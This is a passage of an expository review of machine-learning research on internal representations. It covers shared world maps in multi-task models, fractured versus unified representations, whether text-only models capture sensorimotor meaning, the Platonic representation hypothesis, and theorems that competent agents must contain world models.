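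Each of Park's tasks is many questions in this sense, because the distance to Rome and the distance to Tokyo give a model different information about the same city. This probably explains why probes could recover the coordinates even from single-task models. The proof does not strictly apply to these models, because many of their answers are numbers rather than yes or no, and they answer one question at a time. It shows that a network meeting all its conditions must contain a readable estimate, but not what else the network's activity contains or how its earlier layers compute the estimate.

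### Adding a hundred cities that do not exist

If a model uses one map for every task, it should need to learn a new city's position only once. Park tested this with Atlantis, a group of 100 invented cities in the Atlantic Ocean. Park fine-tuned the seven-task model on 100,000 examples of a single task, each with at least one Atlantis city, and mixed in some of the original data to prevent forgetting. Park then checked whether the model could use Atlantis in the other six tasks.

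Park's score for improvement on Atlantis runs from 0, meaning no gain, to about 1, meaning the model does as well as on ordinary cities. The scale is logarithmic for numerical answers. For example, if the error is 1,000 on Atlantis before fine-tuning and 10 on ordinary cities, cutting the Atlantis error to 100 scores 0.5.

The results depended heavily on the fine-tuning task. Fine-tuning on angles let the model use Atlantis in all the other tasks to a significant degree, while fine-tuning on distances helped only with distances. Transfer also tended to be better between tasks whose single-task models had high CKA with each other. This is puzzling because the CKA comparison used separate models, while the seven-task model had learned all the tasks together.

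Park then fine-tuned the model on each of the 21 pairs of tasks. On each test, a model trained on a pair should do about as well as one trained on only the better of the two tasks. If training on angles raises the compass score to 0.8 and training on distances raises it to 0.1, training on both should give about 0.8. But models trained on pairs that included distance often did worse, so adding correct information about distances often made the model worse at using the new cities in other tasks.

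To see where the model had placed the Atlantis cities, Park fitted a probe to 4,000 ordinary cities and applied it to the new ones. The errors were nearly ten times larger when fine-tuning had included the distance task than when it had not. A model trained with Atlantis from the start placed its cities as accurately as any others, so their mid-ocean location did not cause the errors. The distance task caused the same interference in a model with about four times as many weights.

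Park calls a task divergent if models trained on it alone have low CKA with models trained on other tasks. Only distance qualified, so the evidence linking divergence to damage comes from one task. It is also unclear what makes distance different. A perimeter is a sum of distances, yet models trained on perimeters often formed sheets like those of models trained on angles.

Park proposes that fine-tuning on distances stores the new cities in directions that the other tasks do not use. A network can use a shared map to answer questions and still fail to update that map when it learns. A model fine-tuned on new facts may therefore succeed on the kind of question used in training but fail on other kinds.

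### Two networks that draw the same skull

A shared map that does not update properly may have been less unified than it looked. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary training often produces what they call fractured entangled representations. A representation is fractured when separate mechanisms handle a single idea, like a program with the same calculation pasted into several files. It is entangled when things that should be independent affect each other, as when changing the hair colour in a generated image also changes the trees in the background. Their ideal is a unified factored representation, which encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features apart.

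Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 images, chose one or more as parents, and received a new generation of variants. A small neural network produced each image by taking each pixel's position and returning its colour. An evolutionary algorithm altered the networks' weights and gradually added neurons and connections. One line of pictures eventually led to a picture of a skull.

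Kumar and colleagues took the structure of the skull network, gave it new random weights and trained it by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error. The new network learned to draw a skull that looks exactly the same. Plotting a neuron's activity at every pixel also gives a picture, so they could then compare the two networks neuron by neuron.

In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and some neurons correspond to features such as the eyes or mouth. The whole network uses only 24 distinct patterns. The trained network contains many more, most of them irregular, and left-right symmetry appears only at the output.

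Changing one weight in the evolved network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changes to the trained network produce meaningless distortions. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes this in causal terms, as two representations that match on observed data but differ under intervention.

Kumar and colleagues think the path of learning matters most. The skull's ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like a face, so later features built on existing symmetry. Gradient descent trained the network to match the finished image from the start, with nothing to make it learn symmetry first. The evolutionary algorithm alone does not explain the difference. When earlier researchers used it to reproduce Picbreeder images directly, the resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals.

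These tiny networks each draw a single image, while a language model learns from an enormous range of text. Kumar and colleagues answer this objection by saying that the image is the network's entire behaviour, with each pixel as a separate input, so it is closer to everything a language model can do than to one of its answers. This is a fair point about the number of examples. But all the pixels belong to one fixed picture, and the network is never trained to draw a second face, where a general notion of symmetry would be useful. The skull network is therefore more like one of Park's single-task models than a model with varied training.

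Kumar and colleagues have weaker evidence about language models. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time when the items were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4, its successor, got both right. It may have learned a single way of adding, or enough separate rules to cover both cases. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the answers alone cannot show which.

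### Whether ordinary training can avoid the patchwork

In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, a separate group (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested how much depends on the shape of the network. They first kept the evolved skull network's sparse wiring and retrained its weights. This produced some symmetric features, but not the full organisation of the original. They then started from a dense trained network and repeatedly removed neurons that nearly duplicated others, training the network further after each round. In one case this cut the network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining neurons had much clearer structure.

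To measure organisation, Do and colleagues changed one weight at a time and had a vision-language model judge whether the picture still showed the same object. Their score is the share of weights that pass this test. Networks pruned by three standard methods scored zero on all three test images, while networks produced by their own method scored above zero on each. For each image, scores peaked at a particular network depth. The measure is imperfect because a weight also passes if changing it does almost nothing. Still, the results suggest that gradient descent can find more orderly solutions when the architecture suits the target.

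*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* describes the earlier evidence for unified representations as limited because people had selected the Picbreeder images by hand. Do and colleagues found similar structure in networks for other images, though it was weaker for scenes with complicated backgrounds.

Organisation inside a network is more important if it affects later learning. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, both co-authors of the skull paper, tested this with the function *y* = |*x*|. A network can compute it as

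$$|x| = \max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$$

and then multiply the sum by a slope. Changing that one slope changes both sides of the graph together. A network that has learned the two sides separately may change one and spoil the other.

Lehman and Stanley built such a network by hand and trained others by gradient descent. They fine-tuned each network from a slope of 1 to a slope of 0.25 and back 20 times, using only positive values of *x*. On negative values, the hand-built network forgot much less of the original function than the trained ones did. This worked best when the slope changed in small steps, and the advantage disappeared when the new target was a sawtooth, which does not fit the network's structure.

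They found the same pattern with Picbreeder images. After 30 rounds of fine-tuning on the mouth alone, the evolved skull network still drew the rest of the face properly, while the trained network's face had degraded. When the change was an arbitrary X on one side, both networks forgot a lot. The first mouth targets came from altering the evolved network's own weights, which could have given it an unfair advantage. Lehman and Stanley therefore had an image-editing model create a different open mouth and a smaller nose, and the evolved network again forgot less. Some other edits worked less well.

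In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, including Lehman and Stanley, tried to encourage regular representations during training. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the main network's internal activity, and trained the main network both to do its task and to make that activity easy to compress. In image networks, this produced visibly more regular patterns.

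Sheppard and colleagues also tried the method on a transformer learning division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 96. Models on this task often fit the training examples quickly but generalise only much later, a delay known as grokking. With weight decay, the added network reduced the median number of training steps before the transformer generalised by a factor of about 12, not counting the work of training the added network. The result extends the idea beyond pictures, but only to a small transformer on a single arithmetic task.

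None of the image experiments trained one network on many pictures. Kumar and colleagues suggested doing so, starting with two skulls and then four or eight, to see whether the network would learn a unified representation of symmetry or just a larger patchwork. Park's seven-task model is the nearest substitute, and its results are mixed. Varied training produced a clear map, but fine-tuning on distances still left Atlantis off it. The map may have been fractured, or gradient descent may have failed to update a sound one. To find out, researchers could move a city's representation across the map by hand and check whether the answers to all seven kinds of question change to match.

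## What a model misses when it learns from text alone

In Park's experiments, models learned where cities lay from lines of text in which the cities were only numbers. Distances and angles are easy to write down. It is less obvious that a model could learn from text how a lemon tastes or how a cartwheel feels, because people mostly learn these things by tasting and moving.

If text already contains most of what there is to learn about the world, a model gains little from other modalities (kinds of input), such as images or sound. Otherwise, a model trained only on text should have gaps that tests can find.

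### Comparing ratings from people and models

Psychologists often study what words mean to people by asking for ratings. In the Glasgow norms, 829 people rated English words on scales such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to picture each one is. In the Lancaster norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience each word through six senses, including the sense of the body's internal state, and through movements of five parts of the body. In *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) collected ratings of 4,442 of these words from two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, which had learned from text, and GPT-4, which had learned from text and images.

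They scored each scale by rank correlation, which is 1 if the model and the people put the words in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated:

| Scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven non-sensory scales (median) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Eleven sensory and movement scales (median) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Ease of picturing | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Vision | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Foot and leg movement | 0.38 | 0.58 |

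The journal version, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), adds two Google models, PaLM (text) and Gemini (text and images). It also reports that when the models were asked how strongly they experienced a word, they replied that they had no body. The revised instructions therefore asked how strongly "human beings" experience it.

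A low correlation might only mean that people disagree among themselves. Xu and colleagues therefore checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other. They found no clear shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons on non-sensory scales, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement. All six sensory and movement cases involved GPT-4. The human standard for each sensory scale came from 105 pairs of people, compared with 22,730 for each Glasgow scale. A shortfall is harder to detect with so few pairs, so the sensory comparisons were probably easier to pass.

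They also compared how people and models arrange words when several scales are combined. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, for example, but people place pasta closer to noodles. For the OpenAI models, agreement with people was only about 0.02 lower on the sensory scales than on the non-sensory ones, but about 0.21 lower on the movement scales. For the Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower on both. The weakness on movement is therefore more consistent across the two groups of models than the weakness on the senses.

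### Whether images explain the improvement

If images made GPT-4 better, it should have improved most on scales related to seeing. Xu and colleagues measured how closely each scale relates to seeing by correlating people's ratings on it with their ratings for vision. The correlation is 0.69 for ease of picturing and 0.01 for taste. Differences in this correlation accounted for about 70% of the variation across scales in how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and about 26% of the variation in how much Gemini improved on PaLM.

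The models in each pair differ in much more than image training, though, and their developers publish few details. Some of the gains also look too large for images to explain. A model could learn from text that a banana is easier to picture than justice, so GPT-3.5's score of 0.26 on that scale may be partly due to misinterpreting the question.

Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as GPT-4, and they take this as support for their main finding. But DeepSeek-V3 is a text-only model, so its result suggests that a better language model can make much of the same gain without images.

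### Sensory information in word statistics

A model's ratings may not reflect everything it encodes. Text may also contain sensory information, since people born blind respond to colour words much as sighted people do.

Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, looked for this information in word embeddings learned entirely from Chinese text. Word embeddings are lists of numbers that place words close together if they occur in similar contexts. They collected ratings from native speakers, then fitted a linear probe for each sense and body part and tested it on words left out of the fitting. The probes' predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.62 on average, from 0.39 for taste to 0.78 for vision. For "breakfast", people rated taste at 4.5 out of 5 and the probe predicted 3.0.

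The probe's score of 0.78 for vision is far above GPT-3.5's 0.27. The comparison is rough, because the languages differ and the probe learned from thousands of human ratings, while GPT-3.5 had only its instructions. Still, text evidently contains much more information about what people see than GPT-3.5's answers suggested.

In *Words that make SENSE*, Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026) used about 34,000 English words and phrases. On all 11 scales, their model beat a baseline that gives every word the average rating. Its errors were smallest for taste and smell, where Chen and colleagues found the weakest correlations. Both results can hold because people rate most words near zero on these two senses. Predicting near zero for both "invoice" and "theory" is nearly correct, but it does not show which word people rated slightly higher.

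Gupta and colleagues also had 281 students choose which invented words, such as "crilollering", best fitted each sense or movement. The students' choices correlated with the model's predictions on 6 of the 11 scales. No text describes what these invented words mean, so some of the signal must come from a word's letters rather than from anything written about what the word names.

More recent chat models do better when asked directly. In *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026), 21 models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, including colour, touch, movement and emotion. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of about 0.76 with people's ratings, compared with an estimated ceiling of 0.89 between groups of people.

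The models did much worse when they listed whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". Chlapanis and colleagues sorted the answers into categories and compared how often models and people used each category for each word. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, while the ceiling was above 0.9. The models gave more word associations than people did, and fewer emotions and internal states. Larger models were not reliably closer to people. Training on images had not closed the gap either, since the models included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which both handle images.

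Chlapanis and colleagues found that some patterns of activity in Google's Gemma models tracked sensory or social content. When they strengthened one of these patterns, the model listed more properties of the matching kind. The models therefore encode some of this information but don't use it the way people do. Fine-tuning may be partly responsible, because an assistant that has learned to explain things will tend to define justice instead of mentioning anger at an unfair decision.

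### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues' Platonic representation hypothesis predicts that models will become more alike as they grow and train on more data, even when they learned from different modalities. Photographs and captions are both products of the same world, so a good enough model of either should capture the same underlying things. If the hypothesis is right, developers could use whichever modality is most convenient.

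An image model and a language model have no shared coordinates, so Huh and colleagues compared neighbours. They took a gallery of pictures with captions. For each item *i*, the image model finds the *k* most similar pictures and the language model finds the *k* most similar captions. The score for the item is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

$$s_i = \frac{|N_k^{\text{image}}(i) \cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

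The average over all items is the models' mutual nearest-neighbour alignment.

Suppose the gallery has pictures of a labrador, a poodle, a cat, a tram and a steam train, and *k* is 2. In the image model, the labrador's two nearest neighbours are the poodle and the cat. Its caption is "A labrador waits for the tram", so in the language model they are the poodle and the tram. The models share one neighbour out of two, so the labrador scores 0.5. If the other four items score 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the alignment is 0.7. Choosing two of the four other items at random would give 0.5 on average, so 0.7 is only 0.2 above chance.

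Huh and colleagues found that better language models aligned more closely with image models. They measured alignment on 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia using ten neighbours, which gives a chance level of about 0.01.

### What happens in a larger gallery

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with many more pictures and captions. The alignment between DINOv2, an image model, and OpenLLaMA, a language model, fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million.

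A small gallery may contain only one other car, so both models pick it as the nearest neighbour of a car. In a large gallery, the image model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make, so their choices no longer match even though both are reasonable.

Some decline is inevitable, because ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much stricter test than ten out of 1,024. However, pairs of image models and pairs of language models stayed strongly aligned in the same large galleries. Alignment between images and text was stable when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the gallery instead of the nearest ten items. Ten out of 1,024 is about 1%, so the original experiment measured only this coarse agreement.

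The tendency for better language models to show higher alignment also depended on how many neighbours the comparison used. With a million pairs, it disappeared when the comparison used ten neighbours and came back when it used the nearest 1%. Koepke and colleagues also tested newer language models on the original 1,024 pairs. Alignment levelled off as the models got better at science, mathematics and logic questions, although the trend partly continued on tests closer to plain text prediction.

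The Wikipedia gallery pairs each picture with one caption, but a photograph of a beach could have hundreds of suitable captions, and "a day at the beach" suits countless photographs. Koepke and colleagues used a dataset with 12 generated images for each caption and another with 11 generated captions for each photograph. Alignment fell as they added more of either. When a caption has 12 images, the nearest neighbour of one image is often another image from the same set, while the caption's nearest neighbour has to be a caption for other images. A version of the score that corrects for this stayed stable, so the decline comes from a fault in the measure and isn't evidence against the hypothesis.

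Short captions leave out most of what a picture shows, which could also explain the mismatch. To test this, Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for photographs in ImageNet, a large set of labelled images. Longer captions improved alignment, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words.

The gap between image and language models depended on the measure. With CKA, which mainly reflects the broadest differences between items, their agreement was 83% to 92% of the level between two image models. With a measure that compares the full ordering of distances between items, it was only 51% to 58%. Koepke and colleagues conclude that images and text share a coarse structure but differ in fine detail. However, agreement on the ordering was higher within single classes, such as photographs of one kind of animal (77% to 85%), than for all the images together, which fits their conclusion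 less well.

### Correcting for model size

Another problem, identified in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), is that larger models can get higher similarity scores even when their representations have nothing in common. This affects CKA much more than nearest-neighbour scores. If a network uses 8,000 numbers to represent each of 1,024 items, many patterns in those numbers will match another network's by chance. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives 144 chances of a good match for two 12-layer networks and 1,600 for two 40-layer networks.

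To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, then find the best match between layers again. Repeating this many times gives a threshold τ that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

If τ is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2, and a raw score of 0.45 becomes 0.

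They applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models, using the original 1,024 items. Before calibration, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability. After calibration, the correlation fell to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for nearest-neighbour alignment stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched the image models more closely on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart the items were.

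Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They describe it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since networks with the same overall arrangement would also have the same neighbourhoods.

Koepke and colleagues object that these neighbourhoods are not really local, because ten items are again about 1% of the gallery. The objection is strong because shuffling captions corrects for chance matches but cannot add the closer neighbours that a small gallery lacks.

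### Agreement on links across the whole gallery

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the comparison between local and global measures was unfair because the measures differ in more than scale. Nearest-neighbour alignment depends only on which items are closest to each other, while CKA also depends on how similar they are.

The global measure that ignores distances compares the models' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the shortest total length that connects every item to every other, directly or through other items. A gallery of *n* items needs *n* − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two models have in common. For the labrador, poodle, cat and tram, each model's tree has three links. If both models link the labrador to the poodle and the poodle to the cat, but attach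 the tram to different animals, the score is 2/3.

After calibration, this score generally rose with model capability, as nearest-neighbour alignment did. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods to the structure of the whole gallery.

The tree is a less global measure than it sounds, because it always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the total. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement on the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001 in their largest gallery, so agreement on the tree would very likely fall there too.

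You et al. then gave shared links less weight if the two models disagreed about their length. Stricter versions of this rule weakened the alignment and flattened its trend with capability, for both neighbours and trees. Under the most lenient of the three settings, a link twice as long in one model as in the other still counts for half. Under the strictest, a 1% difference reduces its weight to almost nothing. Any two separately trained networks would probably fail such a strict test, so the lenient setting is more informative about modality.

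### Whether the choice of modality matters

Whether a model learns from images or text seems to matter little for broad categories. Both kinds of model tend to group dogs with dogs, and a developer who wants to sort products into departments could probably use either. The choice matters more when a task depends on details that captions rarely mention, such as the direction a car is facing.

Low alignment does not show that a model lacks knowledge. Two libraries can own the same books but shelve them differently, one by author and the other by subject. A nearest-neighbour test would find little agreement between them. Text embeddings may likewise contain a lot of visual information but arrange it differently from an image model.

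None of these studies isolates the effect of modality. DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, for example, differ in architecture and training method as well as training data. A better test would be to train the same network twice on the same text, once with images added, and compare the results.

The role of action is even less clear, because these comparisons did not include a model that had learned by moving a body. Xu and colleagues suggest that the ratings for movement may be poor because the models lack physical experience, or simply because people seldom write about which body parts they use.

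## Why competence across many environments requires a model of the world

An agent has to deal with how things change as well as how they are arranged. The map inside Park's seven-task model gave the positions of cities, but a delivery robot also has to deal with what happens when it pushes a heavy door. An internal encoding of such changes is a world model, although Zhu notes that people also use the term for video generators and learned simulators, among other things.

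Researchers have long disagreed about whether a capable agent needs a model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a robot could keep sensing and reacting without an internal copy. Many modern agents are model-free, meaning their developers train them to act well without building in a way to predict the effects of their actions. Two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind imply that if such an agent becomes competent enough, it must have learned the information in a world model anyway.

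### Adapting when the environment changes

Suppose an agent decides every morning whether to hang the washing outside, and has learned that a low barometer reading goes with storms. If a child pushes the needle down on a fine day, an agent that relies on this correlation will needlessly keep the washing indoors.

The child has caused a distribution shift, a change in the process that generates the agent's data. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, considered shifts that change a variable in a way that does not depend on the others, such as forcing the needle to "low" or moving it up two marks. They also considered random mixtures of these shifts. The agent receives a description of the shift but cannot retrain.

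Regret is the amount by which the agent's expected score falls short of the best possible one:

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi^*] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi]$$

Here *U* is the score, π is the agent's policy and π\* is the best policy. If each right decision earns one point, and the best policy is right on 90% of days while the agent is right on 85%, the agent's regret is 0.05.

Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent has no regret under any of these shifts, its policies determine a causal model of everything that influences the score. The model specifies which variables directly affect which others, and the probability of each variable given its direct causes. If the agent has a little regret, its policies determine only an approximate model. The model's error grows in proportion to the regret, and it may omit weak causal links.

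The proof relies on finding the mixture of shifts at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose storms come on 20% of days and moving a barometer's needle does not affect them. The agent must predict "storm" or "no storm" without seeing the barometer. An experimenter tells it that somebody will force the needle low with probability *q* and will otherwise cause a storm. The chance of a storm is then 0.2*q* + (1 − *q*), so a perfect agent switches to "no storm" when *q* passes 0.625. From this switching point alone, the experimenter can calculate the original chance of a storm as 1 − 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.2. Forcing the needle high gives the same answer, which shows that the needle does not affect the weather.

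The theorem assumes an agent that would respond well if someone changed any variable that matters, including variables the agent cannot observe and those nobody can change at will, such as storms. This is a demanding assumption for any real system. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer shifts to reveal part of the causal model.

The theorem also covers only decisions that don't change the environment, such as when to hang out washing, which doesn't affect the weather. Richens and Everitt thought they could remove this restriction, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up that, judging by its title, does so.

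### Reaching many goals in one environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents whose actions change their environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the chance of each next state after a given action in a given state stays the same over time. The world model is then a table of these transition probabilities.

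The agent receives goals made of sub-goals in a fixed order. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, so "get to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher" has depth two. A goal can also include alternatives, such as repairing a machine or fetching an engineer, and its depth is then the depth of the longest alternative.

Competence here means a bounded failure rate δ, which is regret as a proportion of the best possible chance of success. If the best policy would reach a goal 60% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 reaches it at least 54% of the time. The bound must hold for every goal up to a given depth.

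Suppose *p* is the unknown probability that a sticky door opens when a robot pushes it. Richens and colleagues recover it from the robot's choices in the following way:

1. Choose two first moves to serve as signals, such as turning left and turning right.
2. Give the robot a goal with two alternatives. It can turn left, push the door ten times and have it open at most *k* times, or turn right, push ten times and have it open more than *k* times.
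3. Watch the first move, which commits the robot to one alternative.
4. Repeat with larger values of *k* until the robot turns left. Call that value *k*\*.
5. Estimate *p* as (*k*\* − ½)/10.

If *p* is 0.7, the chance of more than six openings is about 65% and the chance of more than seven is about 38%. A perfect robot therefore turns right when *k* is 6 and left when it is 7, which gives an estimate of 0.65. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8, because left and right have fairly similar chances of success there. It could not switch at 5, where turning left would succeed only 15% of the time, compared with 85% for turning right. The estimate from this robot would therefore still fall between roughly 0.55 and 0.75.

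### How depth and failure rate limit the error

Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, with one sub-goal for the signal and two for each push. For a goal depth of *n*, Richens and colleagues proved that

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the estimate. With *p* at 0.7, the formula gives these limits:

| Goal depth | Pushes | Failure rate | Largest possible error |
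|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.34 |
| 201 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 201 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.14 |
| 2,001 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.05 |

An agent that handles only shallow goals could have a very inaccurate model of how the door behaves, but for goals of depth 2,001, even an agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate must have an accurate one. This is because small losses compound over long tasks. If a task consists of 1,000 similar steps, an agent with a tenth of the best possible overall success rate must achieve about 99.8% of the best possible success rate at each step.

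Rare events are an exception. For a door that opens one time in a thousand, the limit on the error at depth 201 and a failure rate of 0.1 is about 0.003, three times the true probability, so an agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard.

### Why immediate goals need no model

Richens and colleagues also proved that when an agent pursues only immediate results, its policy may contain no information about the size of any transition probability. Suppose a robot must open a door with its next action, and can push or pull. It only needs to pick whichever works more often. If both work equally often, always pushing is optimal whether the door opens 1% of the time or 99%.

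When an agent chooses between pushing and pulling, the better choice depends only on which works more often. Longer goals can instead compare the results of one action with a fixed number. If the agent must choose between aiming for "at most seven openings" and "more than seven" by pushing, the better choice depends on how often pushing works. An agent with only immediate goals might have a world model, but its success would not be evidence of one.

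### What it means for an agent to contain a model

In this theorem, an agent contains a model if an experimenter can work out the transition probabilities from its policy. A giant table listing the right move for every goal would qualify, even though it never predicts anything. So Richens and colleagues do not claim that an agent uses its model to plan. To show that, a researcher would have to alter the encoding inside the network, as with Maxi's belief about the chocolate.

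One could also object that the goals are nearly direct questions about *p*. A robot that reliably chooses the better side of "more than 70 openings in 100 pushes" has more or less stated the probability, so the result follows largely from how competence is defined. The objection is partly right, since a robot with an excellent delivery record may never have faced such a goal. But ordinary tasks involve weaker versions of the same choice. To choose well between a sticky door and a longer route, a robot has to respond to whether the door opens often enough to be worth trying. Its good choices therefore constrain *p*, but much more loosely.

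Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, treats the either-or goals as bets and similarly concludes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish situations its goals never test.

Richens and colleagues tested the recovery in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They used a simpler bet, between a run of successes and a run of failures. If the probability of success, *p*, is 0.7, ten successes in a row are slightly more likely than three failures in a row but much less likely than two, which gives an estimate of about 0.72. For agents trained on 10,000 random steps, the average error was 0.066 for goals up to depth 10 and 0.031 for goals up to depth 600. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply, but the recovery still worked well on average.

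However, these agents planned with an explicit world model, so the experiment shows that the procedure can extract a model that is known to be there. It does not test the more interesting claim that model-free training produces one.

### Chance and hidden states

The proof assumes an agent that always makes the same choice in the same situation. Many trained agents choose partly at random, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) showed that they must still learn their environment. For these agents, the result requires a failure rate below one half, and the estimate improves more slowly with depth.

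The assumption of full observability is a more serious restriction, because a robot cannot see what is behind a closed door. Cifuentes extends the theorem to environments the agent sees only partly, but Nayebi notes that the goals in this extension still concern things the agent can observe. When the relevant facts are hidden, different environments can lead to the same behaviour, so it may be impossible to recover the transition probabilities.

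For these cases, Nayebi therefore proves instead that success requires memory. If two corridors look identical but one leads to a locked door and the other to an open one, an agent that does well on goals involving those doors must carry some record of which corridor it entered. Nayebi's results also require only low average regret over a chosen set of goals, rather than competence on every goal, so they can still apply to an agent that fails badly on a few.

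### Agents that know only parts of their environment

Requiring an agent to do reasonably well on every goal is especially unrealistic for deep goals. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that for any failure rate below 1, an imperfect agent that chooses actions from the current state and goal alone will exceed that rate on some goal. Such goals are easy to find because small losses compound. If a robot has 99% of the best possible chance of completing one step, it has about 37% of the best possible chance of completing 100 such steps, and less than 1% for 500.

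They argue that real agents model some parts of their environment accurately and others poorly, and that this is often good enough. A robot that fetches parcels needs an accurate model of the front door but may never need one of the cellar. Their method therefore certifies one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition.

The method compares neighbouring counts, such as exactly seven openings in ten pushes and exactly eight. With *m* pushes, a perfect agent's choices place *p* within one of *m* + 1 equal intervals. For an imperfect agent with a failure rate below one half, the error on a certified transition is at most

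$$\frac{1}{1-2\delta}\left[\frac{1}{2(m+1)} + \delta\,p(1-p)\right]$$

In their simulation, with *m* at 100, this gave a limit of 0.67%, compared with 5.31% from the formula by Richens and colleagues. Part of the gap seems to come from counting pushes in one formula and sub-goals in the other. Counting pushes in both would reduce the older figure to about 3.7%, still much larger than 0.67%.

The older formula can give a tighter limit when there are many pushes, because the new limit's second term does not shrink as the number of pushes grows. With *p* at 0.7 and a failure rate of 0.1, this happens beyond about 300 pushes. The new method suits agents that are nearly perfect on a particular step over a moderate number of repetitions.

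Lu, Wu and colleagues' method also requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it, before it can certify anything. Suppose a robot never takes a short cut through a sticky door. That is sensible if the door opens 10% of the time and foolish if it opens 90% of the time, so we can't tell from the robot's choice alone whether its model is right. More generally, they prove that for an agent that performs badly, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour looks competent. The method can therefore be used to audit an agent in a simulator or another well-understood setting, but it is little use for learning how an unfamiliar environment works.

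One test of certification used a maze with 625 states. When a key and a door were placed at certified transitions, the agent reliably collected the key and opened the door. When a pen and paper were placed at transitions that had failed certification, it wandered and often got stuck in loops. These agents also planned with an explicit model, so the test shows that certification can find the accurate parts of a model, but again it does not show that a model-free agent would have a model.

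### Varied training and broad competence

The two theorems concern different kinds of range. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. For example, if a barometer and the weather change in the same time step, the table of transition probabilities may be the same whether storms move the needle or the needle causes storms. An agent can use that table to plan for any goal in its usual environment. It needs to know which causes which only when someone starts moving the needle by hand.

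Both theorems show that an agent that is already competent must have a model, but not that training in many environments makes an agent competent. Experiments on transfer are needed to test that. An agent given varied training could just memorise what to do in each case, as the regression models of Raventós and colleagues did when their pool of tasks was small.

Richens and Everitt make the related point that rewarding an agent for success in many environments gives it an incentive to learn a causal model. However, the agent cannot learn the right model if its data fits several. A century of barometer and weather records from one town may fit either causal direction, but a few days on which a child moves the needle could show that the needle does not control the weather. Training needs to include changes that reveal how the environment works, and even a large number of environments may not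 provide them if nobody moves the needle in any of them.

The theorems imply that an agent needs an accurate model of its environment to succeed reliably at long goals, but an agent with such a model can still plan badly. For example, if an agent can't learn how often a door opens, from its training data or any other way, no training method can guarantee that it will succeed at long goals that depend on the door.

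## How variety in training environments affects transfer to new ones

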